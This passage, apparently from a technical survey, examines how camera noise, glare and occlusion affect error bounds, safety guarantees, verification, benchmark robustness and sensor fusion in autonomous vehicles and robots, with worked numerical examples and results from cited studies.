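*Beyond Confidence* (2025) measured such a loss on image classification. As artificial motion blur increased, coverage on CIFAR-100, a dataset of small photographs in 100 classes, fell from 92.3% to 77.2%. In artificial fog, coverage on the larger photographs of ImageNet rose only from 90.0% to 91.1%. The effect of a change in conditions therefore has to be tested for each system.

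Constant noise can also drift, for instance when a sensor heats up, but an engineer can check it with a few pictures taken with the lens covered. Rechecking a noise estimate that depends on the image, by contrast, requires new labelled examples from every condition.

### Testing the opposite claim

In some respects, input-independent uncertainty is harder to bound. Gaussian noise has no absolute limit. In clear weather, the example camera's error would exceed its one-in-a-million bound of 0.98 m roughly every nine hours of driving, if errors in successive frames are independent. A wider bound would make such errors rarer but could not rule them out. Rounding error, by contrast, depends on the signal but has an absolute limit within the sensor's range.

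Constant noise also gives no warning, because a clear frame with an error of 1 m looks like any other clear frame. But a lens covered in mud produces a dark, nearly uniform image that a simple test can recognise. The car can then stop using the camera's distance estimate, so it no longer needs a bound on its error.

An error that is easy to bound can still be large. A camera with Gaussian errors and a σ of 5 m in every frame has a reliable 95% interval of ±9.8 m, which is of little use in traffic. The example camera is much more accurate in clear weather, although its error in glare is harder to bound.

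Despite these objections, input-dependent uncertainty is still harder to bound when the engineer doesn't know how it varies and the car cannot reliably recognise the bad cases. Moderate glare and a thin film of dirt are examples, because the car ahead remains visible and the network still returns a plausible distance. A detector that caught every frame with a σ above 1 m would help, but a one-in-a-million bound for the remaining frames would have to allow for a σ of up to 1 m. With Gaussian errors, that bound is ±4.9 m instead of ±0.98 m. The engineer would again need many examples of rare conditions to show that the detector catches every frame with a σ above 1 m.

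## Safety guarantees that rest on an error bound

A proof that a car will not hit the vehicle ahead has to allow for errors in the measured distance. Suppose the car needs a true gap of at least 30 m to stop safely, and the camera's estimate is never off by more than *B* metres. If the control system keeps the estimated gap at 30 + *B* metres or more, the true gap cannot fall below 30 m. This argument holds for any camera and any neural network, as long as the error never exceeds *B*.

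If its errors are Gaussian, the example camera is off by more than 0.98 m once in a million clear frames and by more than 9.8 m once in a million frames with glare. A constant margin of 9.8 m covers both cases, but it makes the car keep 8.8 m more distance than necessary in the 95% of frames without glare. A margin of 0.98 m avoids the extra distance, but the camera overestimates the distance by more than that in 31% of frames with glare. The proof's assumption is then false, and its safety guarantee no longer holds.

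The margin may have to be larger than the error bound, because a wrong distance estimate also makes the car brake or accelerate at the wrong time, and the effects of successive errors can add up. The safety constraint in *Certainty Equivalent Perception-Based Control* (2020) therefore multiplies the error bound by a gain, which measures how strongly the control loop amplifies measurement errors. With a gain of 1.5, the two margins above would grow to about 1.5 m and 15 m. *Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (2025) also accounts for successive errors, by checking whether the system stays safe under the most harmful sequence of them.

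### Errors that grow away from the training data

A bound that varies with the situation can avoid both problems. Dean, Matni and colleagues (2019), in *Robust Guarantees for Perception-Based Control*, let the bound grow with the distance between the vehicle's current state (its position and velocity) and the nearest state in the training data:

error ≤ *R* + *S* · (distance to the nearest training state)

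*R* is the largest error on the training data. *S* is the rate at which the error grows, estimated by sampling densely around the training points.

The difficulty is that errors push the vehicle off its planned path, into places where the errors are larger still. Let *D* be the vehicle's largest deviation from the training data if perception were perfect, and *G* the gain of the control loop. The actual deviation is then at most *D* + *G* · error. Substituting this into the first inequality gives

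error ≤ (*R* + *SD*) / (1 − *SG*)

This holds only if *SG* is below 1 and the vehicle stays within the region where *S* is valid. For example, with *R* = 0.1 m, *D* = 0.5 m, *G* = 2 and *S* = 0.2, the error is at most 0.33 m. If *S* is 0.45, the limit rises to 3.25 m, and at 0.5 or above there is no limit. A designer can choose a controller that reacts less strongly to each measurement, but the vehicle will then follow the route less closely.

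Dean and colleagues tested this in the driving simulator CARLA. Standard controllers, which ignored how the errors grow, drifted away from the training data until perception failed. Controllers designed to meet the condition stayed close to that data. The basic model assumes that a given state always produces the same image, so the bound covers a car straying from its usual path but not changes in sunlight along that path.

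### Planning a route with smaller errors

Leeman, Zhan and colleagues (2026), in *VISION-SLS*, plan a robot's route and its steering corrections together, so that the robot can avoid places where its camera is unreliable. They model each measurement as

*m* = *h*(*s*) + *F*(*s*)*w*

where *s* is the robot's state, *h*(*s*) is the measurement that perfect perception would give, and *w* is an unknown number between −1 and 1. (They write the state as *x*, which here already stands for an image.) The error scale *F*(*s*) is the largest error that can occur in state *s*. If it is constant, the bound is input-independent.

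*F* has to depend on the state because a planner needs to know how large the errors will be in places the robot has not reached yet, and it cannot get that from a variance predicted from the current image.

The method first reduces each image to a few numbers. In a simulated parking task, a large pretrained vision network extracts features from a 512 × 512 image, and a small network turns them into three numbers. Each should equal a fixed weighted sum of the car's position and heading. The sums leave out the car's speed, so the controller has to infer it from successive images. Training also rewards numbers from which the whole state can be recovered over several steps.

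Leeman and colleagues then calibrate the error scale on images with known states. For each image *i* they record the error *r*ᵢ, the largest difference between the numbers the network produced and the correct ones. They fit a polynomial *b*(*s*) by minimising

Σ *b*(*s*ᵢ) + γ‖β‖² + μ Σ ξᵢ, with *b*(*s*ᵢ) ≥ *r*ᵢ − ξᵢ and ξᵢ ≥ 0

and use it as *F*(*s*). The first term keeps the polynomial low, the second keeps its coefficients β small, and the third penalises any shortfall ξᵢ where an error lies above it. Apart from the effect of the second term, the best fit leaves a share of about 1/μ of the calibration errors above the curve. With μ = 100, that would be 1%. The curve is therefore closer to a high quantile of the errors than to a strict maximum.

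A curve fitted to 50 images covered 91.4% of the errors on 500 random states in the parking task. Curves fitted to 500 and 1,500 images each covered 99%.

To keep the car away from an obstacle, the planned clearance at each step has to be at least

Σ *g*ⱼ *F*(*s*ⱼ) + an allowance for disturbances to the motion

where the sum runs over all earlier steps *j*, and *g*ⱼ measures how far an error at step *j* can push the car towards the obstacle. If ten earlier images each have a *g* of 0.2, an error scale of 0.5 m requires 1 m of clearance, while 0.1 m requires only 0.2 m. The planner can therefore reduce the necessary clearance by choosing a route with smaller errors.

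In the parking task, an overhead camera watches the car, and a nearly opaque patch covers the middle of the scene. The planned route goes around the patch. Leeman and colleagues compared their method with a certainty-equivalent controller, which plans as if measurements were perfect, and with a controller that seeks out good measurements but adds no safety margin. The certainty-equivalent controller drove through the patch. The table gives the share of runs that violated a constraint, out of 750 runs for each combination of task and method.

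| Simulated task | VISION-SLS | Certainty-equivalent | No safety margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Point robot, error varies with position | 0% | 9.9% | 12.3% |
| Car in the parking task | 1.6% | 6.5% | 55.9% |
| Quadrotor with onboard camera | 0% | 0% | 92.8% |
| Humanoid robot, no camera, constant error bound | 0% | 0% | 98% |

For the humanoid, the error bound was the same in every state, so no route gave better measurements, and the certainty-equivalent controller found the same solution. Leeman and colleagues also tested an adapted version of an earlier vision-based controller on the parking task, and it violated constraints in 27.9% of runs.

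The guarantee holds only if every error stays within *F*(*s*), and 99% coverage does not ensure that. A parking run has 30 steps, so if errors beyond the bound occurred independently, about 26% of runs would contain at least one. Far fewer runs violated a constraint, probably because a single excessive error rarely pushes the car into an obstacle. The low violation rate was therefore observed in tests and does not follow from the proof. The experiments also left out the allowance that the proof requires for approximating the car's motion with linear equations.

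Coverage over random states is also an average, so, like marginal coverage, it can be high overall but low in some regions. If 25 of the 500 test states lay under the opaque patch and all five misses occurred there, coverage would be 99% overall but only 80% under the patch.

Leeman and colleagues note that the bound is most reliable near the calibration data and needs recalibrating in a new environment. They tested the method on a small wheeled robot in an office. The robot stayed safe in all three runs, but these used a constant error bound, so the state-dependent bound remains unproven on a real robot with a camera. For the example camera, *F* could depend on the angle between the car's heading and the sun, which an engineer can calculate from the time and place. Cloud cover and dirt on the windscreen would be harder to include.

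### Guarantees for a whole trip

An error bound that holds for 95% of individual images is too weak for a trip with many images. If each step is treated separately, a 95% guarantee over 90 steps requires about 99.94% per step, which makes the bounds very wide. *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction* (Geng, Waite and colleagues, 2025) instead divides the possible states into a few regions and calibrates one bound for each, so that all the bounds hold simultaneously for 95% of trips.

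They tested this on Mountain Car, a simulated car that has to gain momentum in a valley to climb a hill. A network estimated the car's position from blurred images, with errors that varied strongly along the track. A program used the bounds and the equations of motion to calculate the reachable set, which contains every position the car could have at each step. The widths of these sets over 90 steps added up to 9.8 with two regions and 4.4 with seven, compared with 5.5 for the best bounds that varied only with time. On 2,000 new trips, the errors stayed within the seven-region bounds 95.2% of the time.

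The narrower sets took 256 hours of computation instead of 116. On a small racing car with a laser scanner, the benefit was slight. The program could guarantee about 21 cm between the car and the wall, compared with 20 cm using time-based bounds.

### Perception contracts

A perception contract specifies which readings a perception system may produce in each true state. It must include every reading the system produces, and the controller must stay safe with any reading it allows. But a car has only the reading, so *Learning-based Inverse Perception Contracts and Applications* (2023) maps each reading to a set that should contain the true value. For example, if a camera's distance reading is always within 10% of the truth, a reading of 40 m means a true distance between 36.4 m and 44.4 m, and the car should plan for 36.4 m.

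*Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (Miao, Darir and Mitra, 2026) applied this idea to following another car in CARLA. It combined three roads, three controllers and six kinds of weather into 54 scenarios. All 54 were safe with perfect perception. With real detection networks, the nine scenarios in clear weather were safe, but all 45 in fog and rain ended with the car colliding or leaving its lane.

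Miao and colleagues trained another network to produce a set of possible true states from each reading, and had the controller act on the most dangerous state in the set. This made 33 of the 45 scenarios safe and lengthened those trips by 2.8% on average. In the other 12, the true state was sometimes outside the set, so the assumption behind their proof failed. On separate test data, the set contained the true state 91.2% of the time.

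Nine of the 12 failures involved the same steering controller, and another controller had none, so the damage from a missed state also depends on how the car reacts. Another weakness is that the set depends only on the estimated heading, lane position and distance. If these estimates are the same in clear air and in fog, the set is also the same, although the errors may be very different.

A single interval or ellipsoid can also be a poor shape for the set, as with the pedestrian who may be behind a van. *Gaussian Mixture-Based Inverse Perception Contract for Uncertainty-Aware Robot Navigation* (Du, Kim and Lyu, 2026) uses a union of several ellipsoids, which can cover two separate obstacles without blocking the gap between them. In simulated rooms with a sofa and a chair, a robot using the union reached its goal without a collision in 88% of 50 trials, versus 76% for one ellipsoid and 70%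 for two. The union contained at least 95% of the obstacle points in 98.3% of steps, so good coverage did not ensure a successful trip.

*Perception-Based Beliefs for POMDPs with Visual Observations* (Schäfers, Krale and colleagues, 2026) describes a planner that does not use an error bound. The planner keeps a probability for each possible state and ignores uncertain images or gives them less weight. This made it more robust to damaged images, but it maximises the average result and does not guarantee safety in the worst case.

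### Certifying a network against pixel noise

The bounds so far are based on measured errors and treat the network as a black box. Verification programs instead analyse the network's calculations to prove that no change to a given image, within a specified set of changes, can alter the network's answer.

Small pixel noise suits this approach because it changes each pixel only slightly, whatever the scene. The usual set contains all images whose pixels each differ from the original by at most a fixed amount ε. Although this set is shaped like a box, mathematicians call it a ball of radius ε.

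The simplest method, interval bound propagation, calculates the lowest and highest possible value of each unit in the network, layer by layer. For example, if a unit computes 2*a* − 3*b*, where *a* is between 0.4 and 0.6 and *b* is between 0.1 and 0.3, its value is between −0.1 and 0.9. If the final intervals show that the score for "car" always exceeds the score for "road", the answer cannot change.

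The intervals are often too wide because the method does not track which values depend on the same pixel. If one unit subtracts *a* from itself, the result is always zero, but interval arithmetic gives a range from −0.2 to 0.2. The program α,β-CROWN, which won the competition described in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025), uses linear bounds that track these dependencies and splits difficult problems into smaller ones.

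Randomised smoothing gives a statistical certificate and works for much larger networks. It adds Gaussian noise to many copies of the image and returns the network's most common answer. If the noise has standard deviation τ and the most common answer has probability *p*, no change smaller than τΦ⁻¹(*p*) can alter the result, where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the Gaussian cumulative distribution. The size of a change is the square root of the sum of squared pixel changes.

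With τ = 0.25 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1 and *p* = 0.99, the limit is 0.58. In a two-megapixel image, random noise of one grey level out of 255 has a total size of about 5.5. This exceeds the limit, so the certificate does not cover such noise, although the network may well handle it because random noise rarely takes the most harmful form.

### Why glare and occlusion need a different set

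A ball large enough to include glare also contains changes that no network could withstand. In the clear frame, the outline of the car ahead differs from the road by 100 grey levels. If every pixel may change independently by up to 50 levels, the darker of the two can brighten by 50 and the brighter can darken by 50, which makes the car disappear. Adding 50 levels of stray light to the whole image changes each pixel just as much but leaves the difference at 100, provided that no pixel saturates.

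The remedy is to describe the change with a few parameters. In the earlier formula for veiling glare, the recorded image is the clean image times *T* plus *G*. If *T* and *G* are the same across the image, a verifier has to check ranges for only two numbers instead of for millions of independent pixels.

Occlusion can be simplified in a similar way, by assuming that all hidden pixels take the same value. *Some Complexity Results for Robustness Verification for Binarized Neural Networks* (2026) distinguishes this uniform occlusion from non-uniform occlusion, in which each hidden pixel can take its own value. For a hidden patch of 10 by 10 pixels with 256 grey levels, uniform occlusion allows 256 patches at each position, and non-uniform occlusion allows 256¹⁰⁰. A real van has windows, shadows and lettering, so a proof for uniform patches does not cover it. *FocusBranch* (2026) addresses a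 different set of perturbations, in which any few pixels can change by a large amount. This suits specks or defective pixels, but even a 32 × 32 image has about nine trillion choices of five pixels.

The competition that Kaulen and colleagues report shows the scale of the problems researchers now set for verifiers. A tool earns points for proving a property or finding a counterexample, so a network's presence in the table does not mean a tool proved it robust.

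| Test problem | Parameters in the network | Permitted change |
|---|---|---|
| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | One grey level in every value of a 32 × 32 colour image |
| VGG16, an image classifier | 138 million | From one pixel to all 150,528 input values |
| Generated images of a car ahead | 500,000 to 68 million | Small ranges of distance and four other numbers |

The electronics in the example camera add more than one grey level of noise. With Gaussian noise that has a standard deviation of two grey levels, the largest error among a million pixels is typically about ten levels. The transformers were also reduced versions that classified only about 60% of undamaged images correctly.

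The third problem is close to the task of the example camera. One network generates an image from a distance and four numbers that control the surroundings, and a second estimates the distance from that image. The verifier has to prove that the estimate stays near the specified distance. Large networks are easier to verify with only five inputs, but the proof covers only images that the generator can produce. Geng and colleagues note that it is uncertain how well such generators represent the real world.

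A certificate also shows only that an answer stays the same, not that it is correct, so it cannot make up for information lost to glare.

### Planning for people the camera cannot see

A car can plan for a person at the nearest point of any hidden area. Since that person may be moving, the car also needs an upper bound *u* on their speed. After *t* seconds, the person can be anywhere within a distance *ut* of the hidden area. These positions form the person's reachable set, and the car has to avoid it or be able to stop before entering it.

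Suppose a car passes a parked van, leaving a gap of *w* metres between the van and the car's path, and a person steps out in front of the van and moves straight towards that path at *u* metres per second. The person reaches the car's path after *w*/*u* seconds. The car travels at *v* metres per second, reacts after *r* seconds and brakes at *a* metres per second squared, so it needs *vr* + *v*²/(2*a*) metres to stop.

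If the person appears when the car is at least that far away, the car can stop in time. If the car is closer, it can keep going, and its front will pass the person's line within *r* + *v*/(2*a*) seconds. One of the two always prevents the car from running into the person if this time is no longer than *w*/*u*, which gives

*v* ≤ 2*a*(*w*/*u* − *r*)

The limit is 7 m/s, or 25 km/h, if the gap is 2 m, the person moves at 2 m/s, the reaction time is half a second and the car brakes at 7 m/s². At that speed the car needs 7 m to stop, which is also the distance it covers in the one second the person needs to reach its path. The table shows how the limit changes with the assumptions.

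| Gap beside the van | Person's top speed | Braking | Highest safe speed of the car |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 m | 1.4 m/s (walking) | 7 m/s² | 47 km/h |
| 2 m | 2 m/s (hurrying) | 7 m/s² | 25 km/h |
| 2 m | 3 m/s (running) | 7 m/s² | 8 km/h |
| 3 m | 2 m/s | 7 m/s² | 50 km/h |
| 2 m | 2 m/s | 4 m/s² (wet road) | 14 km/h |

The limit depends heavily on the person's assumed top speed. At 4 m/s, which a running child can reach, no car speed is low enough for a gap of 2 m, so the car would have to move further from the van. Keeping to the limit also does not prevent a person from walking into the side of the car.

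Ordinary perception errors still matter because the car has to measure where the van is. If the gap could be 0.2 m narrower than measured, the car has to plan for 1.8 m, and the speed limit falls from 25 to 20 km/h. Earlier images can allow a higher speed. If the car saw half a second ago that the road in front of the van was empty, a person moving at 2 m/s can have come at most 1 m out of the hidden area since then.

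The same reasoning applies to a patch of the image that the sun has saturated. If the car can see only the next 40 m of road, it should assume there is a stationary obstacle just beyond and drive no faster than about 73 km/h on a dry road. To do this, the car must recognise that the patch contains no information. Moderate glare is harder to handle because it has no clear edge.

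## Effects on accuracy, on averaging over frames and on sensor fusion

A car usually combines successive camera frames, often with measurements from other sensors, so the harm an error does depends on its size and on whether the other measurements share it. Pixel noise varies between frames and between cameras, but glare and occlusion can affect every frame for several seconds and every camera that faces the same way.

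### Measured drops in accuracy

Few tests apply both kinds of uncertainty to the same models. In *Benchmarking and Improving Bird's Eye View Perception Robustness in Autonomous Driving*, Xie, Kong and colleagues (2024) tested 33 models that map a car's surroundings as if seen from above. They damaged images from nuScenes, a dataset recorded by cars with six cameras, in eight ways and at three levels of severity. One of the eight, colour quantisation, stores each pixel with fewer bits. For four of the models, the table gives the detection score on damaged images as a share of the score on undamaged images, averaged over the three levels.

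| Model | Undamaged score | Colour quantisation | Fog | Darkness | Cameras lost | Snow |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DETR3D | 0.42 | 75% | 93% | 66% | 68% | 45% |
| BEVFormer (base) | 0.52 | 68% | 79% | 49% | 61% | 36% |
| BEVDet (tiny) | 0.40 | 56% | 61% | 12% | 65% | 17% |
| SOLOFusion (fusion) | 0.54 | 75% | 83% | 49% | 71% | 26% |

Quantisation reduced these models' accuracy more than fog did, but less than darkness or snow. BEVDet scored far higher with two to five of its six cameras missing than with all six in the dark, so a missing image may do less harm than a misleading one.

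Whether quantisation or fog does more harm also depends on the task. A model that draws a map of nearby vehicles kept 84% of its score under quantisation and 71% in fog. For a model that estimates depth, the relative error rose by 19% under quantisation, 14% in fog, 26% in darkness and 51% in snow.

Quantisation is also an imperfect stand-in for input-independent noise, because the banding it causes in smooth areas depends on the image.

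*RoboDepth* (Kong, Xie and colleagues, 2023) included actual noise in its tests of 42 models that estimate depth from a single image. The tests used 18 kinds of image damage in three groups. MonoDepth2, the reference model for street scenes, kept 84% of its accuracy under bad weather and lighting, 90% under blur, distortion and quantisation, and 79% under noise, pixelation and image compression. DIFFNet, another of the models, kept 90%, 82% and 85% respectively, so blur, distortion and quantisation did the least harm to MonoDepth2 and the most to DIFFNet. The groups also mix the two kinds of uncertainty, since one group contains both blur and quantisation.

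All these models date from before 2024, but newer tests also find that constant noise can do more damage than a visible change in the scene. *COD10K-C* (2026) tests models that outline camouflaged animals and objects. The models kept about 97% of their score in artificial fog, but Gaussian noise cut the score of one, SINet-v2, by 23%. Fog lowers contrast but leaves outlines in place, whereas strong noise breaks up the faint edges that separate a camouflaged animal from its background.

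The two kinds of damage can also cause different mistakes. In examples from *Sparse Recovery Bird's-Eye View Model Soup for Robust Camera-Based 3D Object Detection* (2026), severe Gaussian noise caused a detector to detect pedestrians where there were none, and heavy fog caused it to miss real objects. A false detection could make a car brake unnecessarily and a missed object could lead to it hitting someone, though a detection score may weigh the two errors equally.

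### How the choice of severity affects the result

A benchmark's designers choose how strong each kind of damage is, and that choice can reverse a comparison. *RESBev* (2026) adds Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 10%, 20% or 30% of the image's brightness range. For an image that uses all 256 grey levels, the lightest setting is about 26 levels, more than ten times the two levels that the electronics add in the example camera. *CrowdCC* (2026), a test of crowd-counting programs, uses standard deviations from 0.01 to 0.05 for read noise, or about 3 to 13 levels if brightness runs from 0 to 1.

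Studies also test other kinds of damage at several levels of severity. Xie and colleagues simulate the loss of two, four or five cameras out of six, and *RESBev* simulates the loss of one, two or four. In *CrowdCC*, blurring the distant part of the scene caused a relative degradation of 18% at the lightest setting and 182% at the strongest.

There is no natural way to match a level of noise to a level of fog. An engineer could instead weight each severity by how often it occurs on the road. Read noise would then probably matter much less than it does in these scores, because a working sensor seldom produces noise of 26 grey levels in daylight, while a low sun is common.

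### Glare in current driving models

In *Towards Reliable Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (October 2026), Mammen, Mammen and colleagues tested five current models that answer questions about driving scenes, adding artificial glare, fog, motion blur or lens occlusion to each picture. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on NuScenes-QA-mini, which asks, for example, how many objects of a given kind are present or whether one is moving.

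| Model | Undamaged | Glare | Fog | Motion blur | Lens occlusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 42.1 | 29.5 | 40.6 | 41.5 | 40.9 |
| Gemma4-E4B | 38.0 | 29.8 | 35.2 | 34.6 | 36.3 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 44.5 | 37.2 | 42.3 | 39.8 | 44.7 |
| Alpamayo-1.5-10B | 50.0 | 45.1 | 47.4 | 44.2 | 43.6 |
| DriveFusionQA-4B | 35.3 | 36.4 | 37.7 | 36.3 | 37.2 |

Glare reduced accuracy the most for the three general-purpose models, which are at the top of the table. Alpamayo, which Nvidia built for driving, lost more accuracy from lens occlusion than from glare. DriveFusionQA answered slightly more questions correctly with damaged pictures than with clean ones, which suggests it made little use of them.

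On a second set of questions, taken from French driving theory tests, no model's score fell by more than about two percentage points under any of the four conditions. Knowledge of traffic rules can help a model answer such questions even when the image is poor, so a stable score is weak evidence of how well the model perceives the image.

Qwen stayed about as confident in glare even though its accuracy fell. Its calibration error, the average gap between confidence and accuracy, rose from 49.5 percentage points on clean pictures to 63.4 on pictures with glare. If the model was overconfident throughout, its average confidence was about 92% on clean pictures and 93% on pictures with glare.

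These results also depend on severity. Mammen and colleagues place a bright spot at a random point in the image, with its size and strength drawn at random from preset ranges. At the weakest setting, only the very centre of the spot is sure to turn white, while at the strongest, everything within about 270 pixels of the centre is. The published figures average over this range, so they do not show at what severity the models begin to fail. The study also does not test sensor noise, so it cannot rank the two kinds of uncertainty.

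### Averaging over frames

Averaging is the simplest way to reduce random error. For *m* estimates that each have a standard error σ and a correlation ρ with each of the others, the variance of the average is

σ² · (1 + (*m* − 1)ρ) / *m*

With independent errors, ρ is zero and the standard error shrinks by a factor of √*m*. Averaging ten clear frames with independent errors of 0.2 m therefore reduces the standard error to 0.06 m. If ten glare frames have errors of 2 m with a correlation of 0.9, averaging them reduces it only to 1.9 m. Adding more frames hardly helps, because the standard error cannot fall below σ√ρ, which is also about 1.9 m here.

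A system that wrongly treats the ten glare frames as independent would report an uncertainty of 2/√10, or 0.63 m, about a third of the true value, even though it had the exact standard error of every frame.

Glare errors are correlated across frames because the sun barely moves in a third of a second. The same part of the car's outline is missing from all ten frames, so the network makes much the same error each time. The correlation may fade over longer periods. Suppose it is 0.9 between neighbouring frames, 0.81 between frames two apart, and so on. Averaging ten frames then leaves an error of 1.7 m, and reaching 0.2 m takes about 1,900 frames, or just over a minute, which is too long for a braking system.

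Whether an error depends on the input does not determine whether it is correlated between frames. Averaging reduces shot noise, which depends on the input but is independent between frames. It does not remove the constant bias of a tilted camera. Even in clear weather, a network that receives almost the same image thirty times a second will tend to repeat its mistakes, so the 0.06 m figure is a best case.

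Russell and Reale (2019), in *Multivariate Uncertainty in Deep Learning*, expect most real applications to have both independent errors, such as sensor noise, and correlated errors, such as those from an object that blocks the view in several frames. They tested the difference on KITTI. A network estimated how far a car had moved and turned between two frames, and a Kalman filter combined these estimates with earlier ones and with motion-sensor readings.

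A Kalman filter predicts the current state from past measurements, then moves the prediction a fraction *P*/(*P* + *R*) of the way towards the new measurement, where *P* is the variance of the prediction and *R* is the variance of the measurement. The standard version assumes that errors in successive measurements are independent, but another version allows them to be correlated over time.

| Source of the measurement variance | Position error, standard filter | Position error, filter that allows for correlation |
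|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 0.147 m | 0.136 m |
| Predicted for each image | 0.162 m | 0.129 m |
| Predicted, with training through the filter | 0.138 m | 0.128 m |

Predicting the variance for each image, instead of using a constant, increased the position error by 10% with the standard filter and reduced it by 5% with the second filter. The error in the car's heading fell with both. The standard filter wrongly treats repeated errors as independent, so a good variance estimate can make its position estimates worse. Training the network through this filter partly compensated, because the network learned to predict a larger variance for measurements whose errors were strongly correlated.

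### Two cameras facing the same sun

A second forward camera helps in clear weather. If the two cameras' errors are independent, averaging their estimates reduces the standard error from 0.2 m to 0.14 m. In glare, with a correlation of 0.9 between the errors, the standard error falls only from 2 m to 1.95 m.

Input-dependent errors also undermine the usual argument for redundancy, which is that two independent devices rarely fail together. Suppose each of two cameras misses the car ahead in 1 of 10,000 clear frames and 1 of 50 glare frames, and that 5% of frames have glare. Each camera then misses the car in about 1 of 900 frames overall. If their failures were independent, both would miss it in only about 1 of 830,000 frames.

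But both cameras face the glare at the same time. Even if their misses are independent within glare, both miss the car in about 1 of 50,000 frames, 17 times as often as multiplying their overall miss rates would predict. If the sun saturates the same part of both images, so that they always miss the car together in glare, the rate is about 1 in 1,000 and the second camera is almost useless. The multiplication would have been correct if the miss rate had been constant and the misses independent.

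A backup sensor must not fail under the same conditions as the sensor it backs up. Radar does not use visible light, which is a main technical argument for adding it to cameras, although some carmakers rely on cameras alone. A laser scanner (LiDAR) supplies its own light and works in the dark, but fog and snow can disturb both it and a camera, so Xie and colleagues left fog and snow out of their tests of combined sensors.

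### Combining a camera with a radar

If two sensors have independent errors, the most accurate weighted average gives each a weight proportional to one divided by its variance. Suppose the car also has a radar with a standard error of 0.5 m. A filter that assumes 0.2 m for the camera gives the camera a weight of

(1/0.2²) / (1/0.2² + 1/0.5²) = 25/29 = 86%

and reports a standard error of √(1/29), or 0.19 m. In clear weather, this is correct. In glare, the camera's error is 2 m but it still has 86% of the weight, so the true error of the combined estimate is 1.7 m. The filter continues to report 0.19 m. With the right variance, the camera would have 6% of the weight and the error would be 0.49 m.

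Choosing a different constant does not solve the problem.

| Camera error that the filter assumes | Weight of the camera | True error, clear | True error, glare | Error that the filter reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 m in every frame | 86% | 0.19 m | 1.7 m | 0.19 m |
| 0.49 m in every frame | 51% | 0.26 m | 1.1 m | 0.35 m |
| 2 m in every frame | 6% | 0.47 m | 0.49 m | 0.49 m |
| The correct value for each frame | 86% or 6% | 0.19 m | 0.49 m | 0.19 m or 0.49 m |

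The second row uses the camera's root-mean-square error over all frames, which is what an engineer would measure on a mixed set of test drives. In clear weather the combined estimate is then worse than it could be, and in glare it is still twice as uncertain as the radar alone. The third row is safe but barely uses the camera.

A filter with a fixed variance can at least discard measurements that disagree too much. If the assumed standard deviations are 0.2 m for the camera and 0.5 m for the radar, the difference between their estimates should have a standard deviation of about 0.54 m. The filter could ignore the camera whenever the two differ by more than three times that, or 1.6 m. In glare, this would reject about 43% of the camera's estimates, but the rest would still get 86% of the weight.

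### When a poor camera image spoils a good estimate

Xie and colleagues found a mild case of this in BEVFusion, a network that combines cameras with a laser scanner. Its detection score was 0.693 with the scanner alone and 0.714 with good camera images added. Adding images with quantised colours still helped, giving 0.704, but adding images taken in the dark gave 0.679, which is worse than the scanner alone.

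The loss is small because BEVFusion relies mainly on the scanner. When Xie and colleagues kept only the laser data from the quarter of the surroundings in front of the car, BEVFusion's average precision fell by 89%. Newer networks show the same imbalance. *Multi-Modal Decouple and Recouple Network for Robust 3D Object Detection* (2026) reports that every model tested lost much more accuracy from damaged laser data than from damaged camera images. *MambaFusion* (2026), which describes another such network, suggests that measured geometry can make up for poor camera images better than images can for missing geometry.

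For driving as a whole, the camera can matter more than the laser scanner. *Variance-Guided Spatial Attention Fusion for Robust End-to-End Driving under Asymmetric Sensor Degradation* (Tao, Jin and colleagues, 2026) reports that a driving network called TransFuser did slightly worse with a damaged camera than with a damaged scanner. One likely reason is that a laser scanner cannot detect the colour of a traffic light.

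Tao and colleagues used predicted variance to decide which parts of each sensor's data to trust, and tested their network in the CARLA simulator. The network divides the camera image and the laser data into cells and multiplies the data in each cell by exp(−η*V*), where *V* is the predicted variance and η is a constant learned in training. If a normal cell has a weight of 0.8, a cell with ten times the variance has a weight of 0.11. Mud on part of the lens then affects only the cells it covers. A second weight shifts trust from one sensor to the other.

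The table gives the driving score, which runs from 0 to 100 and combines the share of the route completed with penalties for collisions and traffic offences.

| Damaged sensor | Equal weights | TransFuser | Variance-guided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera | 14.7 | 32.1 | 42.6 |
| Laser scanner | 16.2 | 36.4 | 44.9 |
| Both | 10.8 | 24.5 | 38.2 |

The scores varied by about 5 to 7 points between runs, so the lead over equal weights is clear and the lead over TransFuser is probably real. TransFuser also learns how to combine the sensors, but its weights do not depend on a measure of image quality. To isolate the effect of the variance, Tao and colleagues switched off both weights in their own network. With both sensors about half covered, this raised the error in the planned path from around 0.3 m to 1.3 m. The comparison may exaggerate the benefit of the weights, because the network was trained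 with them on.

The driving tests used the same 13 types of fault as training, but on new routes and sometimes at higher severity. The predicted variance rose to 23 times its normal level for a flare-like bright patch and 6 times for patches of noise, but only to 1.1 times for a colour shift. In training, the network learned to raise the variance in proportion to the damage the researchers had added, up to about 20 times in most of its outputs for a destroyed pixel, so the predicted variances are not measured error variances. They are useful for ranking cells, but a Kalman filter could not use them as they stand.

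Variances from different sensors may not be on the same scale either. In *Uncertainty-Encoded Multi-Modal Fusion for Robust Object Detection in Autonomous Driving*, Lou, Song and colleagues compared false detections in clear weather and dense fog. In fog, uncertainty about position rose sharply for the camera but fell slightly for the laser scanner. A filter that compared the raw numbers would have given the scanner's false detections more weight in fog than in clear weather. They trained a small network to turn both sets of uncertainties into comparable scores, which improved detection by up to 10.67% in extreme weather.

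### Fixed and predicted variance in a Kalman filter

*Aleatoric Uncertainty from AI-based 6D Object Pose Predictors for Object-relative State Estimation* (Jantos, Weiss and Steinbrener, 2025) compares a fixed variance with a predicted one. A drone flies around a power pole, and a network estimates the position and orientation of each insulator on it. A Kalman filter combines these estimates with data from the drone's motion sensors. The fixed variance came from the network's average error on test images. Two small additional networks, trained as described earlier, predict the other variance and increase the processing time per image by less than 1%.

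The filter also needs one insulator as a fixed reference point. In a third version, it always used the insulator with the lowest predicted uncertainty. The table gives the error in the drone's position.

| Flights | Fixed variance | Predicted variance | Predicted variance and changing reference |
|---|---|---|---|
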